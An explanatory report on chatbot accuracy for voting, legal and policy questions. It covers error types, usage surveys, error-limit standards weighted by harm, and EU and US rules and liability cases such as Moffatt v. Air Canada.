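# How accurate must AI chatbots be to explain elections, laws and policy, and how is it tested?

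## Why chatbots get political facts wrong, and who relies on them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions written in ordinary language. In a February survey of 5,119 people, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use them. Some of the questions people ask concern public affairs, such as when voter registration closes, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or what a candidate for governor proposes on taxes. Many of the answers are right, but a wrong one can make a voter miss a deadline or a tenant give up money they are legally owed, and it usually sounds as confident as a right one. To test a chatbot, evaluators ask it questions, compare its answers with an answer key (a dated set of correct answers from authoritative sources), and decide whether its errors are rare and mild enough for people to rely on it. The kinds of error they should expect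 depend on how chatbots produce answers.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a product built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In training, software feeds the model passages from books, websites and other documents and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the parameters, until the model predicts well which word comes next. More training follows, to turn a predictor of text into something that replies usefully to questions. When someone asks a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, the software picks one of the likely ones, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. (Models actually work with fragments of words, but nothing here depends on that.)

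A language model generates dates from patterns learned in training rather than looking them up in a stored election calendar, so it is more reliable on facts that its training text repeated often. The year in which the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to American women appears in many thousands of documents, and models give it reliably. The deadline for requesting a mail ballot in one county in one year may appear in only a handful, among many nearly identical sentences about other counties and years. The model still calculates a most likely date and gives it as the answer, unless training has made "I don't know" more likely. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with logic and arithmetic but cannot supply a date that was missing from the training text. A model whose training text ends in March also has no information about a rule that a state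 adopted that August.

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means looking up documents or web pages before the model answers. The software turns the question into one or more search queries, runs them, and copies passages from the results into the text that the model receives. The model then writes an answer from the question and those passages, usually with links.

Every step of this can go wrong. The chatbot may skip the search and answer from its parameters alone. The query may leave out the county, or the top result may date from the last election. The pages it finds may also be unreliable. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that The Washington Post had chatbots produce some 3,000 voter guides in autumn 2026 and traced much of the false information in them to AI-generated websites. Several large news organisations block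 the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and the newsletter anchorchange argues in *Voters are using AI to fact-check* that this leaves an opening for anyone who floods the web with material made for retrieval. *Who should I vote for?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more online in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points.

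A chatbot can also find good pages and still give a wrong answer. The model can merge two passages about different elections, or fill a gap in the page with something from its parameters, and then attach the page's link to the result. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study by a US group that works on election administration, cites an analysis of Google's AI search summaries from early 2026. Depending on the model, between 37% and 56% of answers to everyday questions referred to sources that did not support them. For voting logistics, some companies have narrowed the problem by choosing the source in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both work with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. anchorchange, whose author sits on that nonprofit's board, concedes that such arrangements mainly cover procedure and that information about candidates is harder.

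### Four kinds of failure

In an invented example, a voter in Marlow County asks a chatbot on October 20, 2026 how to vote by mail. The reply gives four pieces of guidance, and each is flawed.

| Guidance in the reply | The facts in Marlow County | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request your ballot by October 29. | The deadline is October 23. October 29 was the deadline in 2024, before the state moved it. | Outdated answer |
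| Sign the return envelope. | The voter must sign, and so must a witness. | Incomplete answer |
| You can also use the drop box outside Eastgate Library. | The county has no drop boxes, and no document mentions one at the library. | Fabrication |
| Your ballot must arrive by 8 p.m. on November 3 (with a link to the county clerk's page). | This is true, but the linked page lists only the clerk's opening hours. | Unsupported citation |

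An outdated answer was correct under an earlier rule or for an earlier election, but the chatbot presents it as current. An incomplete answer contains only true statements but omits something the person needs to act correctly. A fabrication, which most people call a hallucination, is a statement presented as fact that no source supports. An unsupported citation is a link or reference whose content does not back the claim beside it, whether or not the claim is true.

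Invented facts get most of the public attention, but in Marlow County the old deadline and the missing witness requirement would each keep the voter's ballot from being counted, just as the imaginary drop box would. The bad link does no direct harm, but it removes the voter's easiest way to check the answer, and a reader who sees a link to a county clerk's page may well not open it.

Real errors can be harder to classify. One of the Washington Post's guides, made with ChatGPT for a resident of Missouri, included a Senate seat that was not up for election, which to the voter is plainly a fabrication. The source of another error is less clear. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports on tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in which Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Greenwood lists this among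 the inaccurate answers, but November 4 was Election Day in 2025, so the date may well have come from last year's pages. A tester who sees only the answer cannot be sure whether the date is outdated or invented. The difference matters because fresher sources would correct an outdated date but might not prevent an invented one.

### Why the rules are hard to state correctly

Questions about voting seldom have one answer that holds everywhere for years. The United States runs its elections through 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions. States United points out that registration deadlines, mail-ballot procedures, polling places and candidate lists are specific to a state, a county or even a precinct, and change with every election cycle. A chatbot can therefore repeat an accurate sentence from an official website and still mislead a voter, because the sentence applies to a different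 county.

A chatbot can also give a rule that applies to a different election in the same place. When the British think tank Demos tested AI services on the 2026 Scottish election, the errors it found included a claim that voters needed identification at polling stations, according to anchorchange. Scottish voters have to show photo ID there when they elect members of the UK Parliament, but not when they vote for the Scottish Parliament.

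Many rules also depend on the person's circumstances. A state may set different registration deadlines for people who apply online and in person, and make separate arrangements for soldiers, citizens abroad and first-time voters. People rarely mention these details when they ask, because they don't know which ones matter. A correct reply has to cover each case or ask which applies. A chatbot can't identify a polling place without the voter's address, so the sensible reply is often to send the voter to the state's lookup tool.

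Courts can change voting rules faster than anyone can update voter guides. In July 2022 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held, in *Teigen v. Wisconsin Elections Commission*, that state law did not allow unstaffed drop boxes for ballots. On July 5, 2024, less than six weeks before the August primary, the same court reversed itself in *Priorities USA v. Wisconsin Elections Commission*. That day, two years of news stories and voter guides that had been correct when written became outdated. They remained on the web and in the text companies use to train models.

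Other areas of law raise the same difficulties. A legislature may have passed an amendment that has not yet taken effect, or a city may have added its own rule to the state's. Whether someone qualifies for a benefit can depend on income, household size and the date of the application. Policy is even harder to describe accurately, because a bill changes between its introduction and the final vote, a candidate's promises may not match the candidate's record, and some candidates publish very little. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, who used ChatGPT to compare candidates for the Senate. For one candidate, the reply included a note that less detailed material on immigration was available and that ChatGPT had therefore avoided assigning her generic party positions. This was careful, because generic positions would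 have read just as smoothly and Johnson would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Who asks, and how many

Voters who spoke to NPR used chatbots to research down-ballot races with little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates, and check viral claims. The people in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article mostly wanted to save time. One Californian faced 61 candidates for governor and completed his ballot with Claude in under half an hour. A voter in Baltimore cut his research from about 20 hours to one, and checked some of the links. The web has the least information about minor local contests, so some of the heaviest reliance on chatbots is in races where their memory and retrieval are both weakest.

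It is hard to say how many people rely on chatbots for political facts, because the 2026 surveys give figures from 8% to above 40%. The lowest comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 US adults from October 12 to 18, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) puts use at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones. It also reports that 76% of users had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere, and only 40% had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. A wrong answer to this last group of questions could most directly keep someone from voting, and about 3% of all adults, or some eight million people,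 had asked them. This is a rough estimate based on 427 respondents.

Pew asked only about current use of one tool for one set of elections. Surveys that ask a broader question on any of these points tend to find higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* asked about plans and found that 15% of registered voters in May intended to seek political information from chatbots, though people can state a plan without following through.

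The frequency cutoff an analyst chooses matters as much. In August, Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) puts the share at 15%, counting those who do so at least sometimes. Another 20% answered "rarely", and including them raises the share to 35%.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March poll of 1,000 adults, gives the highest figure in the range. It asked people why they use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 56% answered that they never do, which leaves up to 44% as users. Politics is a much broader subject than an election, and a question that assumes people use chatbots makes it easy to say they do. But wording doesn't explain all of the difference between polls. anchorchange reports a poll with the Rainey Center, a policy group, in which only 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to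 learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, even though the question set no time limit.

Another figure of about 40% is often cited alongside these, but it isn't specific to politics. Pew Research Center found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information of any kind. NPR misreported this as 42% of chatbot users, which would make the share of all adults about half as large. Wilkins made a similar mistake by reporting Pew's 8% of adults as 8% of voters. Anyone using these figures to estimate how many people an error might reach should check what the survey asked and which group answered.

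In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted what they got. Haner reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. But people can report only the errors they notice, and they could easily miss a wrong filing date for a county they don't know.

Many more people see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot, because Google and other search engines now place AI-written summaries above their ordinary results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% do so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Not everyone who sees a summary reads it, but States United cites a figure of 60% of adults who do. Fewer people use them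 regularly. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 15% of adults use AI-powered search results daily, compared with 11% for chatbots. Both shares have roughly doubled since 2024.

These figures cover searches on all subjects and may not hold for elections. In February 2026, during States United's tests, Google began showing only a list of links instead of an AI summary for many election queries, brought the summaries back on some days, and then dropped them again. Google can therefore change how many voters see AI summaries about voting from one day to the next, which partly determines how many read them. Still, 62% of voters in Caucus AI's poll planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times the share who planned to ask a chatbot, according to anchorchange.

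## How accurate is accurate enough

No chatbot answers every question about voting, law or policy correctly, so a tester has to decide beforehand how many errors to accept, and of what kind. There are three main ways to set this limit. The tester can require the chatbot to be as accurate as the official source, and to send people there when it can't be. The tester can instead require only that the chatbot be more accurate than whatever people would otherwise have used. Or the tester can set the limit for each kind of error according to how much harm it does. A chatbot can meet one of these standards and fail another.

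### Matching the official source

States United comes closest to the first view. It points out that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes appear first on its website, and that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility to be right. It therefore calls directing voters to the state's official election site "the single most important measure of voter utility" in its study.

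An answer can be true and still leave out information a voter needs. In autumn 2025, States United's researchers found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026 they collected 402 more answers, nearly all about three states, and found no such errors. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of its answers, so a voter who asked how to register could get the correct steps without learning where to complete them.

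This standard suits questions with a single official answer. A tester can compare a chatbot's mail-ballot deadline with the date on the state's website, and there is little excuse for a mismatch. The standard works less well elsewhere, because state websites vary in quality, as States United concedes, and no election office explains how two candidates' tax plans differ.

Referring people to other sources can also leave them worse off. When Google replaced its AI summaries with links during the study, the average text of an answer shrank from about 225 words to nine, and the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. None of these answers recommended the state's own site. The change removed the risk of a false statement, but voters had to decide for themselves which of nearly ten websites to trust.

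For some questions, a chatbot may help more than the official text. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures. They randomly assigned voters to answer questions about the measures with either BallotBot or a conventional digital guide. The voters with BallotBot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. They would have understood the measures less well if they had been sent to the guide instead, though that might have seemed safer.

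### Doing better than the alternatives

People who don't use a chatbot may email the county clerk, call a government helpline or search the web. These sources also sometimes give wrong answers.

Researchers and auditors have measured how well several official services answer questions. For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2014), White, Nathan and Faller emailed local election offices across 48 US states under invented names. About half of the emails mentioned news about voter ID laws and asked what the sender needed to do to vote. For *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (June 2026), staff from TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the US tax agency (the IRS), walked into IRS offices unannounced and asked about tax law. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (June 2026), they listened to recordings of real calls. The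 Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes test calls with general questions about taxes and benefits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made test calls to the Medicare helpline in 2004 and has also published the Social Security Administration's measurements of its own phone line.

| Service | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US local election offices, by email | 3,326 questions about voter ID, 2012 | 46% brought an accurate answer, though sometimes one that was too general or too narrow. Under 1% brought a wrong one. | White and colleagues |
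| IRS walk-in centers | 61 visits in which staff gave full assistance, 2025 | 54% correct, 46% incorrect | TIGTA |
| IRS phone lines | 200 recorded calls, 2025 | Staff gave inaccurate information in 7% | TIGTA |
| Canada Revenue Agency phone lines | 167 calls with general questions, 2025 | Accurate answers: 17% on individual tax, 54% on business tax, 56% on benefits | Auditor General of Canada |
| Medicare helpline | 420 calls, 2004 | 61% accurate, 29% inaccurate, 10% without an answer | GAO |
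| Social Security phone line | The agency's own monitoring, 2007 | 86.5% accurate | GAO |

The questions differed too much for these figures to be ranked. General questions about the rules seem to be much harder for staff than questions about a caller's own file. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General of Canada, told a parliamentary committee that tax agents were right more than 80% of the time about matters such as whether the agency had processed a return, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. The IRS recordings came from lines that deal largely with people's own accounts, which may partly explain why so few contained errors.

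The error rate also depends on which visits are counted. The 46% for IRS walk-in centers leaves out 19 visits in which an employee, often a greeter near the door, gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief exchange. With those included, 47 of the 80 visitors who reached an employee, or 59%, left without a full and correct answer. TIGTA picked the offices partly by where its own staff were available, so neither figure describes all IRS centers. TIGTA's report gives a likely cause of the errors: the IRS requires staff to use a software tool that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then generates the answer, but the visitors saw that staff did not always use it. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it relies on what it learned in training but should have searched.

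About 35% of the voter ID emails to election offices got no reply, including some that bounced, and another 16% got a reply that did not answer the question, such as a request to phone the office. But of the 2,162 offices that replied, only 23 gave wrong information. Officials who are unsure can stay silent or ask the voter to call, whereas a chatbot nearly always produces an answer. A chatbot could therefore help many more voters than these officials did, but also mislead more of them.

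A test against the alternative can also be very easy to pass. The Canada Revenue Agency's own chatbot, Charlie, answered two of the auditors' six questions correctly. Hogan told the committee that this was better than people could expect if they phoned with general questions. That is true of individual tax, where agents were right 17% of the time, but not of benefits or business tax, where they were right more than half the time. Six questions are also too few to give a reliable score. A chatbot that gets four of six tax questions wrong should not pass just because the phone line is worse. A fairer comparison is with the best source people could realistically use, and Hogan also said that other AI tools had done better than Charlie.

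People often use search engines to learn about political issues. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared search with chatbots in randomised experiments. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first experiment, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a search engine, and the others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. The two topics they had not researched served as a control.

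After researching a topic, people believed true statements more and false ones less, and it made almost no difference whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units, and this effect differed by only 0.02 between the two groups. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users. In separate experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction measurably changed how much true and false information people believed.

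The study's title slightly overstates what its data show. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the 95% interval around their estimate runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could have been worse than search by about a third of the effect of doing research, or better by about half of it. The experiments make a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely but don't establish that chatbots and search are equal.

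Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. They studied one country, four issues and short sessions, and the chatbots mostly lacked web search, which is now standard. Search results now include AI summaries, so searching the web is no longer fully separate from using a chatbot. The four issues were national ones that newspapers cover constantly, so the findings may not hold for local rules and deadlines.

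Taylor and Richey found similar results in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*. They randomly assigned people to research crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. People learned more with either tool than with no help, and the differences between ChatGPT and Google were mostly small. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a chatbot to do at least as well as search on broad policy questions. This standard is too weak for questions about deadlines, because the best alternative is the official website, which is usually right.

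### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The third approach judges errors by their consequences. If an answer gives the wrong opening time for a clerk's office, someone may waste a trip. An error is serious if acting on it could make a person lose a vote, a benefit or a legal right, and a tester has good reason to accept far fewer serious errors.

Official services have made similar distinctions. GAO (2005) reports that the Social Security Administration had one target for payment accuracy and another for service accuracy on its phone line. Errors that could change what someone receives from Social Security were therefore scored separately from general service quality.

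A tester can put the idea into a formula. The expected harm of an answer is the probability of each type of error multiplied by its average cost, added up over all types:

Expected harm = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that an answer contains the first type of error, c₁ is the average harm such an answer does to the person who receives it, and so on. Suppose a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a serious one does 100. Chatbot A makes serious errors in 1% of its answers and minor ones in 5%, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 100 + 0.05 × 1, or 1.05 units per answer. Chatbot B makes serious errors in 0.1% and minor ones in 10%, so its expected harm is 0.20 units, less than a fifth of A's, even though B is wrong more often.

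Even a small error rate also produces many misleading answers when many people use a chatbot. If a chatbot answers one million questions, a serious error rate of 6% means 60,000 misleading answers, and a rate of 0.5% means 5,000.

Not everyone who receives a misleading answer comes to harm. Some people check the link, hear the right date on the radio, or never meant to vote. The harm also depends on the direction of the error, since a deadline given a week too early may only hurry voters, while one given a week too late may keep them from voting. If a chatbot wrongly tells people that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply, and so never discover the mistake. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in ten people acted on a serious error and lost something by it. The 60,000 misleading answers would then harm 6,000 people, and the 5,000 would harm 500. The real share is hard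 to measure, because people who miss a deadline seldom report what misled them.

The calculation must also include abstention, when the chatbot declines to answer or refers the person to an official source. Suppose the company cuts serious errors from 6% to 0.5% of all questions by having the chatbot refer 400,000 of the million people elsewhere. By the same assumption, this spares 5,500 people from harm. But some of the 400,000 will give up or look in the wrong place. If more than about 1.4% of them lose a vote or a benefit as a result, the cautious chatbot does more harm than the one it replaced.

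White and colleagues cite research in which moving a polling place by several city blocks lowered turnout, partly because voters had to find out where to go. When a chatbot refers people elsewhere, the effort required depends on where it sends them. Using a state's polling-place lookup takes a voter a minute. A Canadian with a tax question who followed a chatbot's advice to call the agency would have waited about half an hour on average in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and then had a poor chance of getting an accurate answer. At the IRS centers, staff told 17 of TIGTA's visitors to make an appointment, although the schedule had a slot free immediately or within the hour.

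The main weakness of weighting errors by harm is that the weights are partly a matter of judgment. Reasonable people may disagree about whether losing a vote is ten or a thousand times worse than a wasted trip, and a company that sets the weights itself can choose ones that make its chatbot look safe. But a tester who uses a single error rate also makes a judgment, by giving every error the same weight. Stating the weights at least allows others to challenge them.

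### What an average can hide

All three standards can fail if the tester looks only at overall accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions, of which 20,000 come from a county that has just changed its rules. It gets half of that county's questions wrong and 1% of the rest. Overall it is about 98% accurate, but the county receives about half of the errors and only 2% of the answers.

Chatbot errors are prone to this kind of clustering. A chatbot that relies on an old web page for a deadline may give the wrong date to everyone in the county who asks, while a clerk who misremembers the deadline misinforms only the people who ask that clerk.

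In States United's tests, a figure combining several states would have given Arizona's voters little idea of the answers they were likely to get. Its researchers asked who was running for governor in three states and, when the answer came as written text, checked whether the list of candidates was complete. The list was incomplete in 44.4% of the answers about Pennsylvania, 77.8% of those about Michigan and 100% of those about Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and others could still file. For attorney general, the list was incomplete in 11.1% of the answers about Michigan and 77.8% of those about Arizona.

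People in the same place can also be served unequally. In White and colleagues' experiment, 49% of the voter ID emails with a non-Latino white name received an accurate answer, compared with 43% of those with a Latino name. The researchers could detect this because they assigned the names at random. They found no such bias in reply rates in places where the federal Voting Rights Act imposed extra duties or oversight, although those places differ from others in many ways. Chatbots may also affect groups differently even when they give everyone the same answers. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala report that finding news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

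Tests of policy explanations should compare accuracy across groups, including supporters of different parties and speakers of different languages. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models short passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and scored how well the models conveyed them. On the German material, the models averaged 97% when the passage was clear but 80% when two passages contradicted each other. The failures also varied with the party's name and the language of the answer. A test that used only clear passages would have missed most of these failures.

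A chatbot should meet two error limits, one for all answers together and one for the worst-served group. The second limit prevents good results in large states from making up for bad ones in a small county. It can be somewhat looser because results for a small group are less certain.

### Proposed limits by type of question

The three approaches suit different questions. For deadlines and eligibility, the official source provides the correct answer, and the possible harm justifies a strict limit on errors. Explanations of policy often have no official answer to match, so the accuracy of search is a sensible minimum.

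The numbers in the table below are illustrative proposals. No authority has adopted them, and laws or contracts may impose other duties. The 0.5% error limit for deadlines and eligibility is about half the rate at which election officials gave wrong information when they replied to White and colleagues. A stricter limit for chatbots is reasonable because they reach far more people and seldom leave a question unanswered. It also looks attainable, since States United found no verifiable errors in its second round, although 402 answers are too few to establish a rate that low.

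The error limit for policy explanations applies to atomic claims, the smallest statements in an answer that can be true or false on their own, because a long explanation may contain twenty of them and get one wrong. It concerns faithfulness, meaning the answer says what its source says, without additions, distortions or omissions that change the meaning. A slightly inexact summary of a tax plan seldom causes anyone to lose a legal right, but a chatbot whose summaries are regularly less exact about one party could mislead many voters in the same direction.

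| Type of question (proposal) | Example | Limit for all answers | Limit for the worst-served group | When the chatbot is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and eligibility | By when must the county receive my mail ballot? | Serious errors in at most 0.5% of answers, including omissions that could cost a vote, benefit or right | At most 1% in any state, county or language tested | Link to the exact official page or lookup tool |
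| Stable facts | How long is a US senator's term? | At most 2% of answers wrong | At most 4% in any language tested | Give the likely answer and state the doubt |
| Explanations of policy | What would this bill change for tenants? | At most 5% of atomic claims unfaithful to the source, and results at least as good as with web search | No party more than 2 percentage points worse than the average | Explain what the sources leave unclear or dispute |

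## What laws, government buyers and AI companies require

Neither EU law nor US federal law sets a numerical accuracy level for a chatbot's answers about voting, law or policy. A limit such as 0.5% serious errors binds a company only if it adopts the limit itself or a customer writes it into a contract. Lawmakers and government buyers instead require accuracy in general terms, and most of these requirements cover particular uses of AI, very large online services, or products that governments buy. They give little protection to a voter who asks a free chatbot about a deadline.

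### The AI Act's accuracy duty

The EU adopted its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. Providers must also state the level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions. The Act does not define that level, so two providers of similar systems could declare different error rates. Each would have to justify its own rate by the system's purpose and the state of the technology.

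This duty applies to a chatbot only if it counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its election entry covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. That entry excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

A general chatbot probably falls outside this entry, because the Act defines a system's purpose by what its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their chatbots for general use, not for swaying voters. A chatbot that compares candidates for millions of people may well influence their votes, but the Act's wording does not cover unintended effects. If a campaign built a persuasion bot on the same model, the bot would be high-risk, and the campaign could take on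 the provider's legal duties.

Voting-advice services are harder to classify. Peters and colleagues mention two, ElectoMate and wahl.chat, that generate explanations of party platforms instead of using the fixed questionnaires of older services. People use these services to decide how to vote, but the makers can say they intend only to inform. Peters and colleagues read Annex III as requiring an assessment of any AI application that influences elections, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the wording about intended use.

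Annex III also lists systems that authorities use to decide whether people qualify for public benefits, and systems that help judges research and apply the law. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules to the public does not clearly fit either entry.

Even for high-risk systems, the accuracy duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

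The amendment left the Act's general starting date at August 2, 2026, according to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026). Companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and those with chatbots launched before August had until December 2, 2026 to start marking the chatbots' output as AI-generated, but neither duty covers whether answers are correct.

### EU rules on election risks and personal data

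The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess at least once a year how their services might harm elections and civic debate, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so Google's assessments have to cover the AI answers it shows there. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, which is above the threshold, but the extra duties begin only once the Commission has designated a service.

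The Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks come closer to an accuracy test than the law does. They recommend that companies set metrics for the factual accuracy of AI answers about the electoral process and keep monitoring the results. They do not recommend a score, and a company may use other measures if these reduce the risk equally well. Peters and colleagues note that no standard audit exists, so two companies can assess the same risk in quite different ways.

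Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it can apply when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a candidate, but not when it gives the wrong date for an election. Compliance is also technically difficult. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it.

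### What US agencies must ask of vendors

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the director of the White House budget office, explains how agencies must put these requirements into their contracts.

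Under the order, a truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The last requirement concerns calibration, the match between how certain an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. Vought sets no minimum score for any of these requirements.

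Instead, agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that summarises how the developer trained and tested the product;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A card often includes test scores, but nothing requires the tests to cover voting, benefits or tax law. An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use warrants it, and Vought mentions chatbots that serve the public as a possible example. The agency can then request accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions, comparisons across languages, and details of what the developer did to keep answers factual. The contract should let the agency end the purchase if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

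A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that vendors may evaluate their own performance and that existing contracts are treated too leniently. Both objections have some basis. Agencies can request evaluation results, but these come from the vendors. Agencies have to amend older contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them. However, Vought does not prevent agencies from running their own tests, and some have since provided for this.

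The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directs the department's purchasing officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" when they invite bids, but lets them choose the figures. Systems must also undergo validation tests, including tests of accuracy, before use.

The department's standard contract clause requires the vendor to use "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs". Because this covers the vendor's processes, a single wrong answer would not breach it. If the government reports repeated or systematic errors, the vendor must take reasonable steps to correct them at no extra cost. A vendor that still fails to comply can lose payments and eventually the contract. An agency that wanted to limit how many wrong deadlines a chatbot gives would have to add the number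 allowed, the test questions and the grading method to the contract itself.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, has adopted its own AI contract clause. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 and covers chatbots, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. After complaints from commenters, GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on building in partisan judgments.

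A promise of "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a promise of truthful answers, but the clause also lets the government run automated tests of the model for truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. Vendors must report any material change that makes answers less truthful within seven days, which matters because companies often update their models during a contract.

The current rules are not permanent. Vought's memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The GSA clause is a temporary departure from the agency's purchasing regulation, and a formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow. The Pentagon is still behind on implementation. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles in October. The rules apply only to federal purchases, so a county election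 office that buys a chatbot, or a voter who uses one at home, cannot rely on them.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer

A court can hold an organisation liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but linked to a page with the real rule, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction after flying, and Air Canada refused.

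In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The link to the correct page therefore did not excuse Air Canada. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

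The decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning applies to an organisation that describes its own rules on its own website. A company that offers a general chatbot does not run elections or pay benefits. OpenAI's terms also tell users not to treat its answers as their only source of facts.

Similar warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which the radio host Mark Walters brought after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The Georgia court also ruled against Walters because the journalist had not believed the claim. But in September 2025, Germany's Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that taxpayers fund Campact, a political campaign group.

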